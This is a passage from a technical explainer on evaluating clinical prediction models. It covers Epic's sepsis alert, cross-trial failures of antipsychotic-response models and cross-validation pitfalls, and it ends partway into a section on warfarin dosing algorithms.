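The Michigan team combined two clinical definitions of sepsis. One still used diagnostic codes, but only when the patient also had signs of inflammation and a failing organ. The team also discarded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The choice of label may well have mattered a lot. In a study at another hospital that identified sepsis from diagnostic codes, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But the patients also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

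For version 2, released in 2022, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and, at around the same time, a standard score of their organ function worsens markedly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, which it released in 2018.

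To apply Sepsis-3 to patient records, researchers usually treat an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the label still depends on what clinicians did. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats is labeled as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

The Sepsis-3 onset time may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real sepsis cases.

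Clinicians in this survey would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alert two hours before Sepsis-3 onset counts as early in a validation study, but it would come, on average, five hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. The real gap is probably smaller, because people answering a survey about sepsis are likely to suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

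### Inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, and the score rises at 12.15. The patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 3.00. A tester who compares the score with the onset time will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

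The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a study of this effect in 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5 per cent of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a blood culture order. The scores therefore added very little when a warning would have been most useful. This does not prove that the model was only picking up doctors' suspicions, because patients may show few signs of any kind before a doctor orders a culture.

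Version 2 did better on this kind of test. In one study of four health systems, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before sepsis onset and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Their discussion nevertheless reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis.

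### Version 2 in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far, covering four health systems. It followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. Version 2 combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula. Each health system fine-tuned the model before switching it on, adjusting its parameters to fit the system's own past records.

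To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off score at each one that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. In the table, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not set off an alert, and positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
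| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

One hospital cannot simply copy another's cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and probably far fewer. With Michigan's cut-off of 14, Emory would catch more cases but have many more false alarms.

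Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. An alert that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 per cent of the total.

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the cut-off that caught 60 per cent of cases, positive predictive values of 0.07 to 0.14. Comparing version 2's results with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because version 1 also did better in this newer test. The sites had fine-tuned only version 2, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new design and how much from local data. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted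 some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define Sepsis-3, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

Differences between patients probably explain much of the variation between sites. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less. Many of these patients were probably easy to recognise as low risk, which raises the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

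### Counting patients or predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for ten days gets 960 scores. A patient-level analysis reduces these to one result, usually based on the highest score. A prediction-level analysis judges each score separately, and a score above the cut-off is right only if sepsis follows within a set time, such as 12 hours. Suppose a patient's score passes the cut-off on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Friday. The patient counts as a success in a patient-level analysis that allows any alert before onset, but Monday's alert is a false alarm in a prediction-level analysis with a 12-hour limit.

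At Michigan, version 2's positive predictive value was 13 per cent at the patient level but only 3 per cent at the prediction level with a 12-hour limit. Across the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The study used version 2 without local fine-tuning, and staff did not see its scores.

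| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

They argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. A nurse cannot choose scores this way because she does not know who will develop sepsis or when.

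The AUROC of 0.62 may be unusually low because it is an average of separate AUROCs for each hour after admission. Each one compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are at the greatest risk, does not raise the result. Wong, Currey and colleagues appear to have pooled scores from all hours, and their prediction-level AUROCs with a 12-hour limit were 0.75 to 0.85. Their fine-tuning may also have raised these figures.

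Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which mutes the alert they need.

Whether it is better to evaluate the alert per patient or per prediction depends on what staff do with the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the hospital needs to know how many listed patients will develop sepsis. If each high score interrupts a nurse, the prediction-level figures are closer to what the nurse will experience.

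### Correcting for a different frequency

Sepsis was about three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth. If a model predicts probabilities and two hospitals differ by a pure label shift, in which only the frequency of the outcome changes, an analyst can correct the predictions with Bayes' rule:

log odds(new risk) = log odds(old risk) + log odds(new incidence) − log odds(old incidence)

Suppose a model that is well calibrated in Oregon, where the incidence is 7.1 per cent, gives a patient a risk of 20 per cent. For a patient with the same record at MetroHealth, where the incidence is 2.2 per cent, the calculation is

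−1.39 − 3.79 + 2.57 = −2.61

which is a risk of about 7 per cent. Like resetting the average in Kailuan, this adds the same constant to everyone's log odds. But the analyst needs only the two incidence figures, not a new set of patients with known outcomes.

If only the frequency of sepsis differed between these two sites, the same cut-off would catch 60 per cent of cases at both, with the same specificity. In fact, the cut-offs were 29 and 35 and the specificities were 0.88 and 0.96. With Oregon's specificity and MetroHealth's incidence, about 8 per cent of patients with an alert would have sepsis. The observed figure at MetroHealth was 20 per cent. Fine-tuning could account for part of this difference, because it gave each site a slightly different model. (Epic's scores are not probabilities either, so a hospital would have to convert them before using the formula.)

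After a covariate shift, the correction can make good predictions worse. If one hospital has more sepsis only because its patients are older, and the model already takes age into account, correcting for the difference in incidence would count age twice. A change in the definition of sepsis causes a different problem. A stricter definition makes sepsis rarer, but it also changes which patients count as having it, so the records of patients with sepsis no longer look the same as before.

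### Net benefit and decision curves

Even a hospital that knows its alert's positive predictive value has to decide whether the true alerts are worth the false ones. Net benefit puts both on one scale by weighting false positives by the odds at the decision threshold t:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients assessed. At a threshold of 5 per cent, staff would accept 19 needless examinations to find one patient with sepsis, so each false alarm offsets one nineteenth of a true positive. At a threshold of 15 per cent, each one offsets three seventeenths.

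At Michigan, version 2 had a sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and an incidence of 4.1 per cent after exclusions. At these rates, 41 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alert catches 24.6 of them. It also goes off for 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

| Policy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|
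| Examine patients with an alert | 24.6 − 163 × 1/19 = 16.0 | 24.6 − 163 × 3/17 = −4.2 |
| Examine everyone | −9.5 | −128.2 |
| Examine no one | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5 per cent, using the alert is as good as finding 16 patients with sepsis with no false alarms. At 15 per cent, the hospital would do better without it. The alert breaks even when the ratio of true to false positives equals t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. This happens when t equals the positive predictive value, here 13.1 per cent. The alert also stops being useful at thresholds below about 2 per cent, because about 2 per cent of the patients without an alert have sepsis, and staff who think that risk is worth checking should examine everyone.

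A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. For a model that outputs probabilities, the cut-off moves with the threshold. If staff at Michigan wanted a threshold of 15 per cent, they could similarly raise their cut-off score above 14. The system would then catch fewer cases, but a larger share of its alerts would be right. This supports part of Epic's reply to the 2021 study, since a team that can examine patients quickly and cheaply has good reason to set a lower threshold than a busy ward doctor.

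Net benefit still counts an alert as a true positive when doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis. In the 2021 study, about 12 per cent of alerts were for patients with sepsis, which would make the alert worthwhile at any threshold up to 12 per cent. If only the 183 patients who did not receive prompt antibiotics count as true positives, that limit falls to 2.6 per cent.

### Pooled results and competing definitions

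*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. Two other tools, which predict readmission and death within a year, also did worse than Epic had reported, while its index of patient deterioration did about as well as reported.

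The pooled figure is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The sites' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between sites rather than chance. Nine of the 11 sites also came from a single study. The reviewers could not pool calibration results because most studies reported none. Version 1 is still in use. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations had it, while 95 used version 2.

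Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 locally on Sepsis-3 and ran it silently during 198,494 visits and stays at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern United States. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis to test how much the definition matters.

| Definition | Main use | Incidence | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced cut-off |
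|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. A positive predictive value from a Sepsis-3 study could therefore mislead a hospital that bought the model to improve its SEP-1 quality scores. The decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds. Even at very high cut-offs, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50 per cent.

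None of these studies tested whether patients do better when hospitals use the alert. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, Epic says several organisations have published evidence of better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested an improvement. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would have fallen even if the alert had saved no one.

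## Models of antipsychotic response that passed cross-validation and failed in new trials

Antipsychotic drugs relieve hallucinations, delusions and other symptoms of schizophrenia, but they do not work for everyone, and doctors find a suitable one by trial and error. Researchers have built models to predict before treatment who will improve. They usually test such a model on patients from the study that supplied the training data, because a second study with the same measurements is hard to find. The sepsis studies could not isolate the effect of moving a model to a new hospital, because the hospitals also used different labels and cut-offs. A group of antipsychotic trials with nearly identical procedures allows a cleaner comparison.

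### Five trials and four tests

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five randomised trials that compared antipsychotics with a placebo. The drug company Janssen funded all five, which recruited patients at 194 sites on four continents. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode of schizophrenia, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers. Together the trials had 1,513 patients with usable data, with 99 in the smallest trial and 481 in the largest.

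The main outcome was remission after four weeks. Clinicians rated 30 symptoms from 1 to 7, and a patient was in remission if eight core symptoms all scored 3 (mild) or less. Overall, 34 per cent of patients were in remission, ranging from 24 per cent of the older adults to 47 per cent of the first-episode patients.

The model had 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient got the drug or the placebo. It was an elastic net, a regression that penalises large coefficients so that weak predictors have little or no influence. The fitting procedure minimises

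prediction error + λ × (α × Σ|β| + (1 − α) × Σβ² / 2)

where the βs are the coefficients, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets how readily the model drops a predictor altogether. The team tried 400 combinations of λ and α.

The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Predicting "no remission" for every patient scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

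| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model was fitted to | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

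If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 means that about 57 per cent of the patients for whom the model predicts remission would achieve it. At 0.54, the figure is 38 per cent, only slightly above the 34 per cent for patients in general.

The models had only narrowly passed cross-validation. Of the 18-point fall from 0.72 to 0.54, 12 points appeared when the models were tested on patients from the same trial who were not in the training data, and the other six when they were tested on a new trial. The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement, and with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) instead of the elastic net.

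### The researchers' explanations

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the trials may have enrolled people who are too different, since the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers several stages of illness. But the models also did badly when applied from one trial to another among the most similar trials. They beat chance for only three pairs of trials, all from the trials of adults aged 18 and over, and this result did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement.

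The trials may also have collected the wrong data, or too little. They had no information on patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had linked to outcomes in first-episode psychosis.

Finally, outcomes may depend on the trial itself, such as how it recruited patients or how strictly staff followed the treatment plan. A model fitted to one trial cannot account for anything that was the same for every patient in it. Still, large companies and contract research organisations ran all five trials, so the trials probably differed less from one another than ordinary clinics do.

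Poor calibration may also have contributed. Suppose a model fitted to the first-episode patients, 47 per cent of whom went into remission, predicts remission whenever it estimates the probability to be above 50 per cent. It will probably predict too many remissions among older adults, an error that recalibration could correct.

### What cross-validation estimates

The usual method, k-fold cross-validation, works as follows.

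1. Shuffle the patients and divide them into k equal groups, called folds. Chekroud and colleagues used ten.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other nine.
3. Predict the outcome of each patient in the fold set aside, and record the error.
4. Repeat this for every fold, so that each patient has a prediction from a model that was fitted without them.
5. Average the errors.
6. Fit the final model to all the patients.

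The average in step 5 comes from ten temporary models, and nobody will use any of them. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked what it says about the final model. They distinguish two quantities:

Err_XY = expected error of the final model on a new patient

Err = average of Err_XY over all the training sets of this size that the researchers might have drawn

A hospital that is about to use a model needs to know Err_XY, the error of that particular model. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation is a better estimate of Err, the average error of models fitted to different samples from the same population, than of Err_XY. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, whereas the model's true error depends on the fitted coefficients. The residuals and coefficients are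 statistically independent once the predictor values are fixed, so researchers whose sample happened to produce an unusually good model would not see a better score as a result. The same holds for a single split into training and test data, and for the bootstrap.

Cross-validation estimates how well a training procedure does, on average, on new cases from the same source. Shuffling makes each fold a random sample of the same trial, so the test meets this same-source assumption even if the cases the model is later used on do not.

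### A predictor that works in only one trial

Suppose trial A has 400 patients, half on hospital wards and half at day clinics. Ward staff supervise every dose, and 60 per cent of ward patients go into remission, compared with 30 per cent at the clinics. The wards take blood before breakfast and the clinics take it after lunch, so blood sugar readings are lower on the wards. The model's inputs include blood sugar but not the place of treatment, so it will learn to predict remission when the reading is low.

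This rule correctly identifies 120 of the 180 remissions and 140 of the 220 non-remissions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Each fold of 40 patients contains about 20 from the wards and 20 from the clinics, and the other 360 patients show the same pattern. The rule therefore scores about 0.65 consistently across folds, which looks reassuring.

In trial B, every site takes blood before breakfast. All the readings are low, so the model predicts remission for everybody, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If instead the clinics took blood before breakfast and the wards after lunch, with the same remission rates as in trial A, its balanced accuracy would be 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

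Chekroud suspects something similar in the real trials. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, he attributes the drop to models learning the quirks of a small data set. (The article also reports that accuracy in other trials never got above 50 per cent. The published average was 54 per cent, and the best pair reached 61.)

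### Error bars that are too narrow

Researchers often attach an error bar to a cross-validation score by dividing the standard deviation of the individual errors, s, by the square root of the number of patients:

standard error = s / √n

This formula treats the errors as independent, but they are not. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients, so a few unusual patients can skew most of the ten models in the same way. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that one run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the standard error. Reshuffling the patients and repeating the procedure, as Chekroud and colleagues did ten times, averages out the effect of how the patients were split but adds no new patients.

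Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. Cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. To correct this, the team sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares the result with the error in the fold set aside. They repeat this many times, subtract the part of the disagreement due to chance in the single fold, and use what remains to estimate how uncertain the cross-validation score is. They call this nested cross-validation, though most researchers use that name for a method of choosing settings.

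### Choosing settings on the test folds

Chekroud and colleagues chose the penalty settings with the best cross-validated AUROC and then took the balanced accuracy from the same folds. The highest of many scores is usually high partly by luck. If 400 unrelated models guessed at random on 100 patients, half of whom went into remission, each would score about 0.5, give or take 0.05, but the best would score about 0.65. Elastic nets with slightly different penalties make similar predictions, so choosing among them must have inflated the reported accuracy much less than this. It probably still caused some inflation, particularly among the 99 older adults, where a typical fold contained only two or three remissions.

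In the usual form of nested cross-validation, an outer loop sets a fold aside for testing, and an inner cross-validation on the remaining patients chooses the settings. The model is tested on the outer fold only after the settings are chosen. Any other step that learns from the data, such as selecting predictors or filling in missing values, must also use only the training folds. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, used ten folds and ten reshuffles in both loops, which gives 10,000 inner splits for fitting and testing each candidate setting.

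### Related records in different folds

Random folds also fail when several records come from the same patient or hospital. The sepsis alert produces many scores for each patient. If a researcher randomly assigns individual scores to folds, rather than whole patients, the model may be tested on a patient's Tuesday score after training on the same patient's Monday and Wednesday scores, and it can do well by recognising the patient. Patients at one hospital also share staff, equipment and local habits, so a model can learn a hospital's quirks in training and score better in testing because of them.

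The remedy is to use grouped folds, which keep all the records from one patient, or all the patients from one hospital, in the same fold. Grouping by patient is enough if a hospital will apply the model only to its own future patients, but if the model is meant for other hospitals, the folds should be grouped by hospital.

### Bootstrap correction for optimism

With a small data set, researchers can instead estimate a model's optimism, the amount by which its score on its own training data is inflated. They fit the model to all n patients and record its apparent performance. They then draw n patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and repeat the whole fitting procedure on this sample. The new model's score on its own sample, minus its score on the original patients, estimates the optimism. They average this estimate over a few hundred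 samples and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

For example, suppose the original model has an apparent AUROC of 0.80. If the bootstrap models average 0.82 on their own samples and 0.74 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.08 and the corrected AUROC is 0.72.

The correction can be too small when a model has hundreds of predictors and few patients. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the original patients, so the model is tested partly on patients used to fit it. The .632+ bootstrap, which Efron and Tibshirani published in 1997, gives more weight to patients left out of the sample. Neither version would have revealed the flaw in the blood sugar rule, because every sample comes from trial A.

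### Leaving out a whole trial

Internal–external cross-validation uses a whole trial, hospital or country as the fold. Researchers fit the model to all the groups but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have left out each group once. They then fit the final model to all the data. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of models for patients with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, which researchers tested by leaving out one country at a time. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives a much larger example, a heart failure study of 871,687 people in 225 English general practices.

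A model's average performance across trials can hide a bad failure in one of them. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* advises researchers to at least inspect the differences between centres, and preferably to use meta-analysis to separate real differences from chance, as Patel and colleagues did for the sepsis model.

Chekroud and colleagues used this method for the last row of their results, which has an average of 0.54. If the models had passed, the result would have been weaker evidence than it looks, because the five trials shared a sponsor and had similar protocols. In the blood sugar example, if ten trials all followed trial A's routine, the rule would score 0.65 whichever trial was left out, but would still fail at a hospital that takes everyone's blood before breakfast. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* makes the same point about care settings that are missing from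 the data. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* recommends leaving out clusters over relying on a single external study, but notes that the developers usually run the test themselves, so it lacks the independence of an outside evaluation.

### Too many predictors for too few patients

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply to Chekroud and colleagues. It attributes the failures more to the models than to the trials, arguing that 217 predictors were too many for at most 1,414 training patients. A model can fit noise in each useless predictor, so adding predictors can worsen its performance on new patients.

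They took 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five, and kept 33 predictors: the 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient got a drug or placebo. They drew training and test patients at random from all the trials combined, in the same numbers as the original study, so that differences between trials could not cause a failure. The elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to bring the total back to 217, its accuracy fell to 0.54, the same as in the original study. A random forest's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 random columns.

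A combination of five kinds of model did better, scoring 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. When Hieronymus and colleagues left out one trial at a time, 16 of the 18 results were within the range expected for randomly drawn test patients. On three further trials, which had no placebo group, the combined model scored 0.68.

These results weaken the claim that differences between trials make prediction impossible, but parts of the test were easy. The 33 predictors had shown promise in preliminary analyses, which may have used some of the same patients, and the team tuned several models on all 18 trials. The 0.68 from the three further trials is better evidence because those trials were not used for tuning. But they tested drugs from the same development programmes, and fewer of their patients dropped out.

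Having too many predictors also cannot explain all of the original result. It may account for the 0.54 across trials, but the models that scored 0.60 in cross-validation had the same 217 predictors and far fewer training patients, so they should have done worse. Some of the difference may come from choosing the penalties on the test folds, and some from real patterns specific to one trial. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out an effect of differences between trials.

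### Noisy outcomes and weak predictors

Remission is also a noisy outcome. It requires a rating of 3 or lower on all eight core symptoms, so a one-point disagreement between raters can change the result. Suppose half the patients go into remission and clinicians misclassify 15 per cent of each group. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.65 would then score about 0.61. But this noise lowers scores both within and between trials, so it explains the low scores overall better than the gap between within-trial and between-trial scores.

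Hieronymus and colleagues used simulated data to test how strong a predictor must be for a model to detect it. With 400 patients and ten strong predictors among 90 useless ones, the elastic net reached 79 to 100 per cent of the best possible performance, depending on the predictors' strength. With 50 very weak predictors among 450 useless ones, it reached only 41 per cent, even with 1,600 patients. They conclude that the routine measurements in psychiatric trials probably include no strong linear predictors of outcome, because researchers would have found them by now. If so, larger trials would help, but accuracy may still be modest. They describe their own scores of 0.63 to 0.68 as far from clinically useful.

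### Psychiatric models that carried over

Coutts and colleagues had more success with two trials that differed more from each other than Chekroud's did. One enrolled people with established schizophrenia, mostly in middle age, and the other enrolled younger Europeans in a first episode. They trained a model on each trial to predict remission at three months and tested it on the other.

| Model built on | Cross-validation | Seven other sites in the same trial | The other trial |
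|---|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia (594 patients) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| First episode (323 patients) | 0.62 | – | 0.66 |

The model for established schizophrenia lost no accuracy at new sites within its own trial, although the estimate is rough because those sites had only 83 patients. In the other trial it was less accurate and its calibration was worse, with the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rising from 16 to 23 percentage points. It overestimated the risk that first-episode patients would not go into remission, probably because 68 per cent of them did, compared with 31 per cent of the patients it was built on. Whether a model transferred also depended on the outcome it predicted. Models that predicted a 25 per cent reduction in symptoms did not transfer between the trials in either direction.

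Some of this accuracy comes from how ill the patient is at the start, which the doctor already knows. Patients with mild symptoms are already close to the cut-off for remission. When Coutts and colleagues divided the patients with established schizophrenia into four groups by initial severity, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.60 to 0.62 in the two middle groups and 0.50 to 0.57 in the mildest and most severe. They cite the middle groups as evidence that the model uses more than severity. That seems right, but every group scored well below the overall 0.69, which suggests that a good part of the overall accuracy comes from differences in initial severity.

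Evidence from depression is also mixed. Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (*Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, 2025) report that models combining clinical features with brain connectivity carried over substantially between two antidepressant trials with 363 patients in total. Richter, Emden and colleagues (*Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, 2025) built a model with only five predictors, including neuroticism and general functioning, and tested it on nine outside samples. Its predictions of depression severity had an average correlation of 0.60 with the patients' actual scores. But the model mainly estimated how depressed they were at the time. Forecasting how patients will respond to treatment is harder, and validating predictions of the treatment's effect across trials is harder still.

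Prediction error sometimes rises only slightly on new data. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* analyses depression data in which testing on patients from other regions gave errors only 3 to 4 per cent larger than testing on a random split. Even so, the choice of split changed the error more than the choice of model did. Most psychiatric models have never been tested on external data. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes for patients with a mood, anxiety or psychotic disorder* cites two earlier reviews, in which 20 and 30 per cent of studies included external validation.

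## A warfarin dosing algorithm in a population it was not built for

Warfarin is a blood thinner that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes and clots, for example in people with an irregular heartbeat or a mechanical heart valve. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause serious bleeding. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022), in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, cite patients whose required doses ranged from 0.5 mg to 60 mg a day. Because the right dose varies so much, doctors start with a guess and adjust it using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the patient's blood clots. For most patients the INR should be between 2 and 3.

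A dosing algorithm is meant to make the first guess more accurate. It is a policy because it outputs the action itself, unlike the psychiatric models, which predicted whether a patient would improve. Warfarin is also unusual because the right action eventually becomes known. Once the dose no longer needs adjusting, the patient's record contains the dose that keeps the INR in range, called the stable dose.

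### The 2009 equation

Two genes have the largest known effects on the warfarin dose a person needs. CYP2C9 codes for an enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of warfarin, and people with a slow version of the enzyme need less of the drug. VKORC1 codes for the protein that warfarin blocks, and a common variant of the gene also lowers the required dose.

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, a collaboration of 22 research groups on four continents, published its algorithm in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). It built the algorithm on 4,043 patients and tested it on another 1,009. The algorithm is a linear regression that predicts the square root of the weekly dose from age, height, weight, race, two kinds of interacting drug, VKORC1 genotype, and two slow variants of CYP2C9, \*2 and \*3. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution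 and its progress* (Fahmi, Elewa and El Jilany, 2022) lists the coefficients. One copy of \*3 subtracts 0.94 from the square root. If a patient's other terms add up to 6, the recommended dose is 36 mg a week without \*3 and about 26 mg with one copy.

Giving every patient the same dose missed the stable dose by an average of 13 mg a week. A version of the equation without genetic data missed by 9.9 mg and the full version by 8.5 mg, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information a doctor can collect without a genetic test.

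*Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos* (Steiner, Giles and colleagues, 2021) describes 5,049 of the consortium's patients, of whom 55 per cent were white, 30 per cent Asian and 9 per cent Black. Fewer than 1 per cent reported Hispanic or Latino ethnicity.

### Three randomised trials

A randomised trial can test a recommender directly by assigning each patient at random to one of two dosing rules. The difference in average outcome between the groups then estimates the difference in policy value between the rules, at least for the kind of people who enrolled. Three large trials did this for warfarin.

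| | EU-PACT (2013) | COAG (2013) | GIFT (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 455 | 1,015 | 1,597 |
| Ancestry | About 98% white | 27% Black | 91% white, 6% Black |
| Reason for warfarin | Irregular heartbeat or clots | Mostly irregular heartbeat or clots | Hip or knee replacement |
| Comparison group | Fixed starting doses | Equation without genes | Equation without genes |
| Length of genotype-guided dosing | 5 days | 5 days | 11 days |
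| Time with INR in range | 67.4% v. 60.3% | 45.2% v. 45.4% | 3.4 points higher with genotyping |

According to Fahmi and colleagues, EU-PACT used the consortium's algorithm, while COAG and GIFT used a similar one that Gage and colleagues published in 2008. All three trials tested patients for \*2, \*3 and the VKORC1 variant.

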